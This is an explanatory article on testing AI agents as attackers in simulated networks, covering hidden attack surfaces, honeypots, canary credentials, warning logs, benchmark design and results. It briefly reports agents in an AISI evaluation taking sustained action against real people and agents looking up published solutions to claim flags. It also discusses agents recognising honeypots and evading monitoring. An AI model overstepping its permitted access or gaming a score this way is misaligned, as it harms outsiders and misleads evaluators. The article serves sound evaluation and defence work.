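# Cyber-range evaluations of AI agents: measuring missed attack surfaces, triggered honeypots and warning logs

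## What a cyber range is, and what hidden surfaces, honeypots and warning logs are

A cyber range is a simulated network of hosts (physical or virtual computers) and services, isolated from real systems, where people practise or test attack and defence. In *Cyber Ranges*, the US standards agency NIST lists the established uses as hands-on training in a safe and legal setting, product development, and assessing an organisation's security. A range may include a small imitation of the internet, with its own web pages and email.

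More recently, evaluators have begun to put AI agents into ranges as attackers, to learn how far they could get in a real network without giving them access to one. Keeping the agents isolated matters in practice. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, then tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before it resumed most of its testing.

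### Agents, harnesses and the course of an intrusion

An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. The model itself only produces text, and software called the harness turns that text into actions. The harness gives the model tools such as a command line, feeds their output back to it, keeps some memory of what has happened, and repeats the cycle until the agent stops or its budget runs out. In Cybench, a widely used set of 40 security puzzles, the harness kept the last three exchanges in memory and stopped unguided agents after 15 steps, according to Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*.

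The choice of harness can greatly change a result. Yan also describes tests on MHBench, a set of 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 hosts each. Claude Sonnet 4 captured critical assets in 3 of the networks with the best earlier harness and in 37 with Incalmo, a harness in which the model picks broad steps and specialised helper agents carry them out. A range result therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and a poor score may be due to the harness.

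An intrusion usually begins with reconnaissance, when the attacker finds out which addresses, services and web pages the target exposes. The attacker then breaks in, often through a flaw in a web application, and gains a foothold, the first machine or account under their control. From there the attacker explores the network, collects passwords, gains higher privileges and moves from host to host towards an objective such as a customer database. The steps across hosts from entry point to objective make up the attack chain. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Fudan University, divides an attack in much the same way.

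Long chains are hard because one failed step can end the attack. An agent that completes each step 80% of the time would finish a five-step chain only about 33% of the time (0.8^5), assuming independent steps and no retries. Consistent with this, real agents that had gained a foothold in *RangeFactory* (2026) had trouble extending it. Its test set has 1,148 ranges built on 287 attack chains.

### Why evaluators moved from puzzles to ranges

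Before ranges, the standard practical test was capture the flag (CTF), a puzzle borrowed from hacking contests. Organisers hide a string of text, the flag, on a deliberately vulnerable system, and players score by retrieving it. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) distinguishes three formats: the common "Jeopardy" format, a set of separate problems that each test a specific skill; contests in which teams attack each other while defending their own services; and cyber-range exercises in a realistic network. Jeopardy puzzles tend to point at the weak spot. For example, one Cybench task description includes the instruction "capture the flag on otp:80", which names both the server and the port to attack.

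Ghanem (2025), in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained why the institute started with such puzzles and why it then moved on. AISI often gets access to a model only shortly before release, so it needed tests that could be run and graded automatically. A CTF is easy to grade this way because the grader only has to compare two strings. Public contests also provide a human baseline. In Cybench, the fastest human teams took from 2 minutes to 25 hours, depending on the task. But players publish their solutions online, so a model may have seen them in training, and a pass-or-fail grade doesn't show how far a failed agent got.

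Ghanem's larger complaint was that CTFs lack realism. Most run only on Linux and consist of a few containers (lightweight simulated machines) that can all see each other, so a quick scan shows the player the whole network. They have few false leads and rarely include defensive monitoring. Real intruders spend much of their time on slow searching that would bore a human contestant, but Ghanem expected to learn the most about models from that searching.

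He conceded that one could fix each of these faults in a CTF separately, by adding a monitor here or a useless host there, so the line between a CTF and a range is partly a matter of degree. AISI still chose to build its ranges from scratch, with several operating systems, firewalls between parts of the network, and clues in one place that help explain another. Its ranges at the time also assumed that the attacker had already got in, so they could test movement between hosts but not whether an agent would have found the way in.

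Another reason to change was that the puzzles were getting too easy. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, November 2025) reported that GPT-5 had come 25th in one of the year's hardest contests, ahead of 93% of the human entrants. In a study by the research organisation RAND, people with AI help almost never solved the harder challenges. RAND later gave the same CTFs to the coding agent Claude Code, which solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*).

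Models still differed in their range results at that point. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level CTF attempts. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached the end in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. That lead did not last long either, and by December two OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

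In *CyScenarioBench*, the security company Irregular also argues for testing whole scenarios. Its researchers found that models often handle single tasks well but then fail to put them in sequence or to recover from their own errors. They conclude that single-task tests underestimate the risk. The finding seems to suggest that such tests overestimate it, since a test that hides these failures would make a model look more capable than it is. Either way, a score on isolated tasks is a poor guide to what an agent will do in a network.

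### An example network of five hosts

The remaining terms are easier to tell apart with an example. An invented wholesale company has a public website and four internal machines. An attacker can reach the internal machines only after taking over the web server.

| Host | What it is | Role in the range |
|---|---|---|
| Web server | Public website with a customer portal | Entry point; contains a hidden surface |
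| File server | Staff documents | Second step of the attack chain; holds a real password and a canary credential |
| Database server | Customer records | Objective |
| Print server | Ordinary office printing | Decoy host |
| Fake payroll server | Looks like an old payroll system; no employee uses it | Honeypot |

The attack chain runs from the web server to the file server to the database server. The flaw that lets an attacker in is on an old page for exporting invoices, which a visitor sees only after logging in as a customer and opening a past order. This page is a hidden surface, meaning something vulnerable that the agent must discover before it can attack it. A hidden surface can also be an unlisted parameter (an input that a page accepts), a service or an entire host. An agent that is able to exploit the export page may still fail because it never finds the page.

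The print server is a decoy host, which here means a host that is not on the attack chain. It is a real service with up-to-date software, and staff use it every day. An agent that attacks it wastes time but may not set off an alarm.

The fake payroll server is a *honeypot*, which NIST's glossary defines as a system, or a resource such as a file, designed to attract intruders. No employee has a reason to open the server, so the company monitors it and treats any contact as suspicious. Both the payroll server and the print server are decoy hosts because they lie off the attack chain, but only the payroll server is also a honeypot.

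Decoys and honeypots are easy to confuse because specialists in cyber deception often use "decoy" for a fake asset that raises an alarm. Liu and colleagues use the word for hosts off the attack chain and list honeypots separately, among the defences. A reader who mistook their decoy counts for honeypot counts would greatly overestimate how many traps the agents faced.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) distinguishes between tripwires, which are meant to reveal an intruder's presence, and honeypots, which are meant to let defenders watch the intruder's methods, according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to know how your business is using honeypots*. The fake payroll server could be both, because a login attempt would reveal the intruder and convincing payroll screens would keep them busy while the company watched. Companies already use such traps, and the NCSC found them effective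 against attacks after a series of trials, though ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and 'cyber deception' tactics* also includes a warning that they can create a false sense of security.

A canary credential applies the same idea to a password or key. On the file server, a document titled "backup passwords" contains an administrator login that opens nothing. The real password for the database server is in a dull maintenance note two folders away. If anyone tries the fake login anywhere on the network, the company knows that someone has been reading files they should not have. The NCSC calls such planted items honeytokens and counts them among tripwires.

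A trigger is a recorded interaction with a honeypot or canary credential that meets the evaluator's stated threshold. The threshold matters because many agents begin by scanning every address they can reach, including honeypots such as a fake payroll server. If the evaluator counts any connection, nearly every run in which the agent gets inside the network will include a trigger. Counting only login attempts will produce far fewer triggers.

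NIST defines a log as a record of events, and one sense of *event* in its glossary is any observable occurrence in a network or system. An employee printing a delivery note is an event in this sense, so an ordinary log mostly records ordinary work. A warning log is a record in which defensive software has marked an action as suspicious, whether or not anyone reads it. If an agent tries twenty passwords on the file server within a minute, the software writes a warning log and may do nothing more.

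An alert goes to a defender for action. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, in its glossary *Explore Terms*, defines it as a notification about a specific attack. The wholesale company might send an alert for every login attempt on the fake payroll server and every use of the canary credential, but only store the warnings about failed passwords. An intruder could then trigger dozens of warning logs in a night without alerting a defender.

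### What the three measures are meant to reveal

A score for reaching the objective leaves out most of what happened during the run. The table below gives invented results for three agents. Each agent had one run against the wholesale company and started with only the website's address.

| Agent | Found the export page | Copied the database | Triggers | Warning logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 0 | 2 |
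| B | Yes | Yes | 2 | 60 |
| C | No | No | 0 | 1 |

Counting missed hidden surfaces is meant to show how thorough an agent is. Agent C never logged in as a customer, so it never saw the export page. If the company had hired Agent C to check its website, it would have received a clean report despite a serious flaw. Yan reports that insufficient exploration accounted for 67.5% to 80% of failures in CVE-Bench, an earlier test built on 40 known flaws in web applications, when agents got no description of the flaw. These figures help explain why evaluators measure exploration, but they are a weaker guide to current agents because the tested agents ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

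Triggers are meant to show how well an agent judges targets. Agent B attacked the fake payroll server and then tried the canary credential on the database, while Agent A passed over both and used the password from the maintenance note. A careful human intruder would wonder why an unused payroll system was open, and the evaluator wants to know whether the agent's choices show similar caution. A count of zero is harder to interpret. Agent C, like Agent A, triggered no traps, but only because it never got far enough to meet one.

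Warning logs are meant to show how visible an attack would be to a defender. Ghanem said that an agent's ability to avoid a monitoring system was probably the first thing he would want to check. AISI's test of Mythos Preview did not show whether the model could do this, because the ranges had no active defenders and agents were not penalized for actions that would have set off alerts. AISI therefore declined to say whether the model could attack a well-defended network. Agents A and B would have looked equally successful in such a test, although a company with someone watching for alerts might well have stopped Agent B before it reached the database.

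Measurement still falls short of these aims. Liu and colleagues reported that agents missed hidden surfaces, triggered honeypots and left warning logs, but they quantified only the missed surfaces.

### Who uses the results

AI laboratories need to know before releasing a model whether it calls for extra safeguards or restricted access. They already rely on simpler tests for part of this decision. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues describe one of these, Cybench, as widely adopted by AI companies. Government institutes want assessments independent of the developer. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, which is part of NIST, jointly published *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model. Ghanem expected such work to inform regulation, and for that purpose ranges need to resemble the systems whose failure would do the most harm.

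Company defenders have a more immediate use for the records, which show what an automated attack looks like from the defending side. Ghanem hoped to turn them into specific advice. So far the public advice has been broader. After the Mythos Preview test, AISI recommended security updates, access controls and comprehensive logging. When GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. Security teams need the more detailed measurements from the ranges to decide where to put their next honeypot or which warnings deserve an alert.

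## Building the range

A range produces these measurements only if its builder plans for them. If a security team wants to know whether agents fall for a fake payroll server, the builder has to put one in the range, record every contact with it and tell readers where it was.

AgentCyberRange is a good example because Liu and colleagues describe most of its construction in detail. It has two separate parts. In the first, the agent looks for flaws in 15 web applications from the outside. In the second, it enters 8 simulated company networks through an exposed host and tries to take over as many other hosts as it can.

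### Target software

The builder first chooses between software written for the test and software that people already use. Test software is easier to control because the builder knows everything in it. Real applications are better for measuring how well an agent searches, because they have the login pages, settings and order forms it would have to work through in an actual attack. Liu and colleagues chose real applications, including WordPress (website software), phpBB (forum software) and ComfyUI (software for running AI-generation workflows).

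The builder must also choose between containers and virtual machines. A container shares the operating system of the computer it runs on, while a virtual machine is a complete simulated computer with its own operating system. Containers need much less computing power. Liu and colleagues used them and ran all their experiments on one server with 32 processor cores. AISI instead filled powerful physical servers with virtual machines. Ghanem explained that containers would have made it hard to include Windows hosts or realistic network monitoring.

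AgentCyberRange consists of containers and leaves out attacks on Windows domains, the central login systems of many company networks. This is a large omission for a company whose staff log in through Windows.

### Network layout

A builder can avoid the flat layout of most CTFs by putting firewalls or other barriers between parts of the network. The AgentCyberRange networks have 15 to 23 hosts each, spread over three to seven subnets (separate sections of a network). Only a few hosts connect two subnets. An agent has to take over one of these before it can see the hosts in the next subnet, so finding hosts becomes part of the test.

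Network size had a fairly small effect on success in *RangeFactory*, which placed the same attack chains in networks with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible hosts. The models were told which services were vulnerable. From the smallest network to the largest, success fell by about 10 percentage points for all four models, and the median number of tool calls rose by 51% to 74%. The extra hosts mostly added work for the agents, so a large network combined with a tight budget could lower scores much further.

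Builders can design each network by hand or generate many automatically. Generation is fast. *RangeFactory* took an average of 16.2 minutes to set up a candidate network and attack it for the first time. Ghanem objected that generated networks rarely have the linked clues that AISI wanted in its own ranges.

A range needs informative documents to test whether agents properly search the systems they take over. In one of the hand-designed AgentCyberRange networks, the agent has to take over the company wiki, find a password there for the company's code repository, and study the code of a third application to find its weakness. Agents took over the wiki but didn't search it properly, and none completed the route without hints.

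Most ranges also lack real users. In a university poster, Platt, von Bereghy and colleagues (2026) describe this as a common fault of hand-built labs. Their system generates a whole company from one file and simulates staff activity on its Windows hosts. This activity is especially important for measuring warning logs, because nearly every unusual record in an empty network comes from the agent. Detection therefore looks easier than it would be in a working office.

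### Weak points

The 110 flaws in the AgentCyberRange web applications are of three kinds, and each has a different advantage.

| Kind of flaw | Number | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-day: not yet publicly known | 18 | A model cannot have read the solution | The advantage ends once someone publishes the flaw |
| One-day: publicly disclosed | 56 | A real mistake in real software, with a documented location | A model may remember a published attack |
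| Synthetic: inserted by the builder | 36 | The builder decides how hard it is to find | May not resemble the mistakes that programmers make |

Researchers who use zero-days also have a duty to the people who use the software. Liu and colleagues reported theirs to the developers before including them, and sometimes waited for a fix and then used the flaw as a one-day. No attack instructions are public for these few one-days, so they too are hard to solve from memory.

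Liu and colleagues added the synthetic flaws specifically to test exploration. An agent could have found flaws on a front page by trying a standard attack on every visible input field, so the team put them behind ordinary application workflows, the steps a normal user follows. In WordPress, for example, they removed a safety check from a function in the administration area. As with the wholesale company's export page, an agent must get into that area and find the function before testing it.

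The range also excludes flaws that nobody could find without inside knowledge of the code. This makes 110 a fairer denominator, because every flaw an agent missed was discoverable from outside. But the main results pool all 110 flaws, and only about a third are synthetic (calculation: 36/110). An agent's overall score therefore mainly measures how it handles flaws that arose naturally.

### Decoys and honeypots

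The eight AgentCyberRange networks have 156 hosts in total, of which 43 are on attack chains. Liu and colleagues label the other 113, or 72% (calculation), as decoys. They included decoys because most hosts in a real network offer no quick way in, and an attacker has to judge which are worth the effort. The label also covers services that keep the simulated company running. Some of the networks also contain honeypots, but the paper does not give their number or location.

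A trap's location can greatly affect whether an agent triggers it. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested small models on a mock web service that leaked a real access key. In the first experiment, he placed the traps beside the route to the protected records. The agent took the leaked key and exported the records in six requests, without touching a trap. When he replaced the leaked key with a canary credential, a different agent used it in 19 of 20 sessions.

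This comparison exaggerates the effect of location, because the second agent's instructions also told it where to look. The first experiment had only one session for each trap design. Still, the results suggest that a builder could raise or lower the trigger count considerably just by moving the bait. A builder would be sensible to include traps both on and beside the attack chain and to count the two groups separately.

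Ghifiardi also ran a version in which he closed the leak but set no trap. Agents exported the records in all 20 sessions with the leak open and in none with it closed, whether or not there was a trap. The trap revealed the attacker but prevented nothing further. Without that control, he might have credited the trap with stopping the attacks.

Agents can learn to recognise common honeypots, so the choice of product matters too. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test of an attack agent called Rouxii, which identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed the telltale signs, and in 19% otherwise. A builder who installs a popular honeypot with its default settings may end up measuring whether the agent recognises the product.

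### Defensive software

Defensive software can block an attack, record it, or both. AgentCyberRange includes antivirus software that blocks common attack files. One network also has a program that quarantines suspicious files, monitors running processes and outgoing connections, and can stop any it classifies as malicious. In some networks, an AI defender also responds to suspicious behaviour.

Blocking shows whether an agent can adapt, but it makes warning counts harder to compare. An agent that the software stops early will probably leave fewer warnings than one it lets through, even if the stopped agent was clumsier. To compare warning counts, a builder should also run a version in which the software records without blocking.

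It is not entirely clear which AgentCyberRange networks have defences. Liu and colleagues list defence evasion as a required technique for four of the eight networks, but they also describe their first network, which is not one of those four, as defended.

Builders who use an existing platform may have less choice. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran agents on the commercial PRO Labs of the training company Hack The Box, where testers cannot look inside the hosts or install their own defenders. They could measure how far an agent got, but had to move to other platforms, including the open-source MHBench, to study defence. A builder who mainly needs logs could use Attack Range, from the log-analysis software maker Splunk. It builds labs from templates and collects their logs, but its main purpose is to test detection rules, so the builder would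 still have to add a realistic company around the labs.

### Reset between runs

During an attack, an agent may leave files behind, change a password or crash a service, which would make the network easier or harder for the next agent. Hand-built labs are difficult to restore, and Platt and colleagues generated the whole company from a file partly to solve this problem.

Liu and colleagues wrote a toolchain called CAGE to run their tests. For each run, CAGE starts the agent in a new container, gives it a separate copy of the target, checks that the target is ready, and cleans up afterwards. Small programs called adapters translate the same task and step budget into the commands each harness accepts. CAGE also stores the exchanges between agent and model and the reason each run ended, so an evaluator can distinguish an agent that gave up from one that lost its connection to the model.

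Much of this work is the same for every range. The AI Security Institute's *Inspect Cyber* is an open tool meant to save teams from rewriting their setup code for each new benchmark.

Each fresh copy should have new passwords, because later models could learn the old ones from published logs. Ghifiardi generated new random credentials for every session. Builders should also record any planned restarts. Some AgentCyberRange hosts restart during a run to test whether the agent can regain access, and someone reading the logs could mistake a restart for a fault.

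### Proof of success

An agent may report a success that never happened, so the evaluator needs evidence from the target itself. CAGE uses two checks for the web applications, the first of which looks for the effect of the attack. For a database flaw, the verifier (the program that does the checking) searches the data the agent retrieved for a random canary string stored in the database. The agent can't guess the string, so retrieving it is good evidence that the attack worked. Unlike a canary credential, the string raises no alarm.

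The second check compares the web address in the agent's submitted attack with the address of the reference flaw. An application may have several database flaws, and the string alone would not show which one the agent used.

In the networks, the agent is instructed to write a marker file on each host it takes over. Where the task requires administrator rights, the file must go into a folder that only an administrator can write to. The verifier periodically checks the hosts for these files.

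These checks guard against false claims of success, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they may undercount partial progress and alternative routes.

| Check | What it confirms | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Canary string | The attack read from the database | A flaw that the agent found and described correctly but did not fully exploit |
| Matching address | The agent used a flaw on the list | Real flaws that are not on the list, or another address that leads to the same flaw |
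| Marker file | The agent could write files on the host | Passwords found, or data copied without taking over the host |

GPT-5.5 produced an example of the second row when it found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI that let an attacker write files outside the intended folder. The discovery was more impressive than many on the list, but it didn't count towards the score. Liu and colleagues confirmed it by hand and reported it separately. The address check could also err in the other direction, because it can't distinguish between two flaws of the same type at one address.

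Marker files can miss a successful attack. At the wholesale company, an agent could find the real database password and copy every customer record through the normal login. It would achieve the objective without taking control of the database server, so it would leave no marker there. Ghanem preferred to check for real effects, such as whether data had left the network. Such effects are closer to what a company fears, but the builder has to define and test each one separately.

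The unit of success also affects which results can be compared. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted captured flags on two platforms and fully controlled hosts on a third. Their agent captured 52% of the flags in one 15-machine lab and took over all 16 hosts in a military scenario. Because the units differ, these figures don't show that the military network was easier.

Even a simple host count can be unclear. AgentCyberRange's host table lists 43 hosts on attack chains, but its published success rates, both for single attempts and for the best of three, all work out to multiples of 1/41. Perhaps two of the hosts had no scored marker, and publishing the denominator would confirm whether that is the reason.

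### Planted routes and real systems

Builders who plant an attack route in a range know at least one way to succeed and can calculate what share of the planted flaws an agent missed. SpecterOps, a security company that AISI credits with designing and building ranges for its research, advertises "known completion paths" in *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

A planned attack route may not work in practice, so *RangeFactory* keeps a network only after an agent, working from detailed instructions, has completed the whole attack. When it matched vulnerable programs carefully, 190 of 200 candidate networks passed the environment checks, but only 120 could be attacked from start to finish. Those checks alone would have let through 70 networks with no demonstrated route. When it joined programs at random as a comparison, 88.5% of the networks started correctly, but only 4% had a route that its validation agent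 could complete.

This procedure has its own bias, because it removes routes that the validating agent finds too hard. When a stronger model retried 150 rejected networks, it completed 12. Completing one route also doesn't rule out others. The ComfyUI discovery shows that AgentCyberRange has the same limitation. Its 110 flaws are the ones its builders knew about, so an agent that found all of them could still have missed something.

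Irregular's *FrontierCyber* has no planted flaws. The agent faces current phones, databases, browsers and other real products, and isn't told where to look. Each challenge specifies the system, the agent's starting position and a goal, such as reading a protected file. A hidden flag or canary value proves success. Some challenges use old versions with known flaws, but the agent still has to find its own route to the goal.

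Since nobody knows the solution beforehand, Irregular predicts how difficult each challenge will be from features such as the starting privileges and how closely experts have already examined the code. It also plants markers to detect partial progress. On one phone, it installed an app whose unusual name should not be visible to a web browser. If a model working through the browser mentions that name in its reasoning, it has probably got past a barrier, even if it never reaches the goal.

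Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on the same 226 challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86, which works out to 15% and 38%.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The improvement is large, but most of it would not have shown up on easier tasks. On Irregular's short network-attack tasks, the older model already averaged 94% and the newer one reached 100%.

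The difficulty bands are less convincing. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular warns that individual predictions may be wrong, but the band averages are out of order too. Small differences could be chance, and the company does not say how many challenges are in each band. Both models attempted the same challenges, so the comparison between them doesn't depend on the bands.

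The Elite result is the hardest to interpret because an unsolved FrontierCyber challenge may have a solution that both models missed, or no solution at all. Without a tested route, a score of zero doesn't show that the agent failed at something possible. The same uncertainty means that nobody can calculate what share of the hidden attack surfaces an agent overlooked.

Real systems also change. Once a flaw becomes public, finding it is no longer a discovery, so Irregular freezes the software versions and rules in a snapshot. It adds that even runs on the same snapshot are not comparable if they are months apart. Because the flaws may still endanger users, it withholds the technical details, which makes the results harder for others to check.

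FrontierCyber is therefore better for showing how far the strongest models can get against current products. Planted flaws are still needed to measure what an agent misses, provided the builder reports unexpected discoveries alongside the score.

### What a builder should publish

Anyone who wants to inspect the AgentCyberRange networks must apply through the dataset page, OpenCyberRange's *PostExploitBench*, where staff review each request by hand. The terms forbid using the files to train models. These restrictions are a reasonable way to keep the solutions out of training data, but they mean most readers will have to rely on the paper, even where it omits details.

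A short specification would be enough to make the counts interpretable, and it need not reveal how to carry out any attack. If future models might read it, the builder can publish exact locations after retiring the range. For the wholesale company, it could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hosts on the attack chain | 3: web server, file server, database server |
| Hosts merely off the chain | 1: print server; ordinary service, no known flaw, contact raises no alarm |
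| Honeypots | 1: fake payroll server, on the same subnet as the file server; product and settings listed |
| Canary credentials | 1: on the file server, two folders away from the real password |
| What counts as a trigger | A login attempt on the payroll server or any use of the canary credential; scans do not count |
| Sensors | Login monitoring on all internal hosts; a traffic monitor between the web server and the internal network; both record without blocking |
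| Planted flaws | 1 synthetic flaw on the export page; full route completed before testing |
| Reset | New copy of every host and new random passwords before each run |

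## Setting the agent's instructions, tools and budget

The specification for the wholesale company describes the network, but the evaluator also has to decide what to tell the agent, which tools to give it and when to stop it. These choices can change how many traps the agent triggers and how many warnings it leaves in the logs, even if the range stays the same.

### The AgentCyberRange prompt

Liu and colleagues published their prompts, so readers can check what behaviour they encouraged. For the network tasks, they tell the agent that all actions in the range are authorised and that it should take over as many hosts as it can. Their advice starts with "Iterate aggressively". They explain that scoring is "breadth-first", so basic access to several hosts usually earns more than full control of one. They also tell the agent to "keep moving" and use as much of its 500-step budget as possible.

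The AgentCyberRange prompt does not mention honeypots, alerts or defenders, and the agent loses no points for triggering a trap or an alert. The closest it comes to a warning is advice not to spend equal effort on "hardened/decoy entries". Decoys in AgentCyberRange are hosts off the attack chain, so this advice is about saving time. The agent still gets this hint at Level 0, the lowest of three hint levels, where it is supposed to know only the address of its entry point.

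A human tester hired on these terms would have little reason to be quiet either. The agents' repeated honeypot triggers and warning logs therefore show how they behave when noise isn't penalized, but not whether they could be discreet if it were.

Noisy activity was somewhat risky in the networks with an AI defender, which could react to repeated failed logins or heavy scanning. Liu and colleagues intended this risk to make agents balance exploration against stealth. But the prompt contained no warning of this, so the agents would have had to work out for themselves that they were being watched.

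The same instructions may have contributed to the agents' failure to search the company wiki properly, which Liu and colleagues attribute to weak information gathering. An agent told to keep moving has a reason to leave the wiki early. Repeating the task without that advice would show how much it mattered.

The prompt for the web tasks, by contrast, asks the agent to explore as much as possible and to continue after its first finding until the budget runs out. The agents still missed hidden surfaces, whereas their noise in the networks was consistent with what the prompt there encouraged. The missed surfaces are therefore better evidence than the noise of a limit on what the agents could do.

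AgentCyberRange has no alert penalties, and the AISI ranges had none in April 2026. Three months later, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* listed the same omission.

### How much instructions can change

*Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), the source of the 19% and 97% honeypot recognition rates mentioned earlier, provides the best evidence that wording matters. It compared two groups of agents that had the same models, tools and targets and differed only in their prompts. Both groups came across the telltale signs of a honeypot about equally often, but the uninformed agents rarely interpreted them as signs of a trap. The informed agents misjudged the real service only 0.7% of the time, so they were not just calling everything a honeypot.

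However, they told the agent in the prompt what the signs meant and how to use them to classify a host. A general warning that traps may exist would leave more to the agent's judgement and might have a much smaller effect.

A warning can also affect progress. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the Tularosa study, an experiment with 130 professional security testers. Those who were only told there might be deception made less progress and spent more effort, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys. If agents react the same way, a lower trigger count could partly be due to their making less progress.

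Instructions explain only part of why agents fail at stealth. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) gave eight models a short, neutral prompt that never mentioned stealth, and a panel of three AI judges examined the complete record of each run. The agents solved the task in 527 of 771 runs, and the panel found a stealth failure in 189 of those, or 36% (calculation). The share ranged from 15% for Trinity Large to 45% for GPT-5.6 Sol (calculations).

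Every model received the same prompt, so the prompt cannot explain that spread. Some of it may come from which tasks each model solved, since some were much easier to complete cleanly than others. The judges also counted errors such as deleting data or exposing a password, so these figures cover more kinds of carelessness than warning logs would.

An agent told to be stealthy can still trigger many alerts. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues included stealth in their attacker's instructions, yet the monitoring software in one military range recorded 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes. They had no matching run without that instruction, so it may have reduced the number of alerts or made no difference.

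*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) varied the instructions more systematically. It gave one model five personas based on known hacking groups, from aggressive to very stealthy, and tested each against two AI defender models on a company network and a military network. All ten attacks on the company network succeeded and all ten on the military network failed. But the study ran each combination only once, and a persona could affect how much noise an attack makes without changing who wins.

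### Tools and harness

The AgentCyberRange agents had a machine with standard attack tools, and the prompt named many of them, including scanners and password-guessing programs. Such a list can save agents the steps they would otherwise spend finding out which tools they have. It may also steer them towards methods that set off more warnings, so an evaluator who wants to compare warning counts should publish the list and keep it the same in every run.

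Internet access needs particular care. In one of the Hack The Box labs, a team of agents run by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues appeared to capture 19 of 27 flags, but the researchers accepted only 14 because the agents had looked up published solutions. Internet access can also put outsiders at risk, as AISI's incident with real people showed.

When models run in different harnesses, it is hard to separate the model's effect on the results from the harness's. Liu and colleagues ran most models in their developers' own harnesses. At Level 0, GPT-5.5 in Codex took control of 31.7% of the target hosts, and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code took control of 15.0%. Some of that gap may be due to Codex rather than GPT-5.5.

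Three of the models, Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1, ran in Claude Code and scored between 11.4% and 15.0%. Sharing a harness makes their results easier to compare, although Anthropic built Claude Code for its own models, which may have given Opus an advantage.

Liu and colleagues tried PentestGPT-V2, an agent whose harness is designed for security testing, on the wiki route that every other agent had failed without hints. With the same prompt, tools and budget, it also failed. It could scan and test for weaknesses, but it didn't search systematically for passwords or use its partial progress to get further.

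Liu and colleagues conclude that specialised design alone does not overcome the main difficulties. That is reasonable for this route, but they chose it because every other agent had failed on it. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether PentestGPT-V2 would do better on tasks of ordinary difficulty or leave fewer warnings.

Other results suggest that the effect of a harness depends on what it changes. Incalmo, which takes over the detailed work, made a very large difference on MHBench. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mainly varied the number of agents. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 14 verified flags whether it worked alone or with helpers. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, captured at most eight, though technical faults cut short most of its solo runs.

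A minor setting can affect how careful an agent looks. The StealthBench harness stopped any command after 30 seconds, while some targets required a 60-second pause after too many requests. Each task had a clean solution that needed no waiting, but Dawson and Wood acknowledge that the time limit made backing off awkward and may have encouraged the agent to look for a way around the pause. An evaluator who saw only the verdict might blame the model for behaviour that the harness had encouraged.

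### Steps, hours and tokens

Liu and colleagues allowed 150 steps for each web task and 500 for each network, with a two-hour limit on both. Step limits are simple to apply across harnesses, but they don't control how much activity an agent generates. An agent can open a single page in one step, or run a script that sends thousands of requests, so warnings per step would be a poor measure of how noisy it is.

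The two-hour limit may have affected some models more than others. GLM-5.1 averaged 111 minutes per network run at Level 0, which suggests that many of its runs ran out of time, while GPT-5.5 averaged 85 minutes. Slow servers could lower a model's score regardless of its ability to attack.

An intruder who works slowly may attract less attention, but an agent with a two-hour time limit can't wait long between actions. To test whether an agent can be discreet, the evaluator needs to give it enough time to work slowly.

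AgentCyberRange's two-hour limit would also be too short for the hardest ranges. The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successful runs on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Antipov, 2026, *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*), so all twelve would have counted as failures under that limit.

AISI limits its range runs by tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On The Last Ones, it allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the agents used compaction, which shortens the earlier history so that a long attack still fits into the model's working memory.

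GPT-5.5 used an average of 37 million tokens per AgentCyberRange network, just over a third of AISI's allowance (calculation). The ranges and harnesses differ too much for a direct comparison, but the agents could probably have scored higher on AgentCyberRange.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and Irregular, reports that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so further gains remain possible but require larger and larger budget increases.

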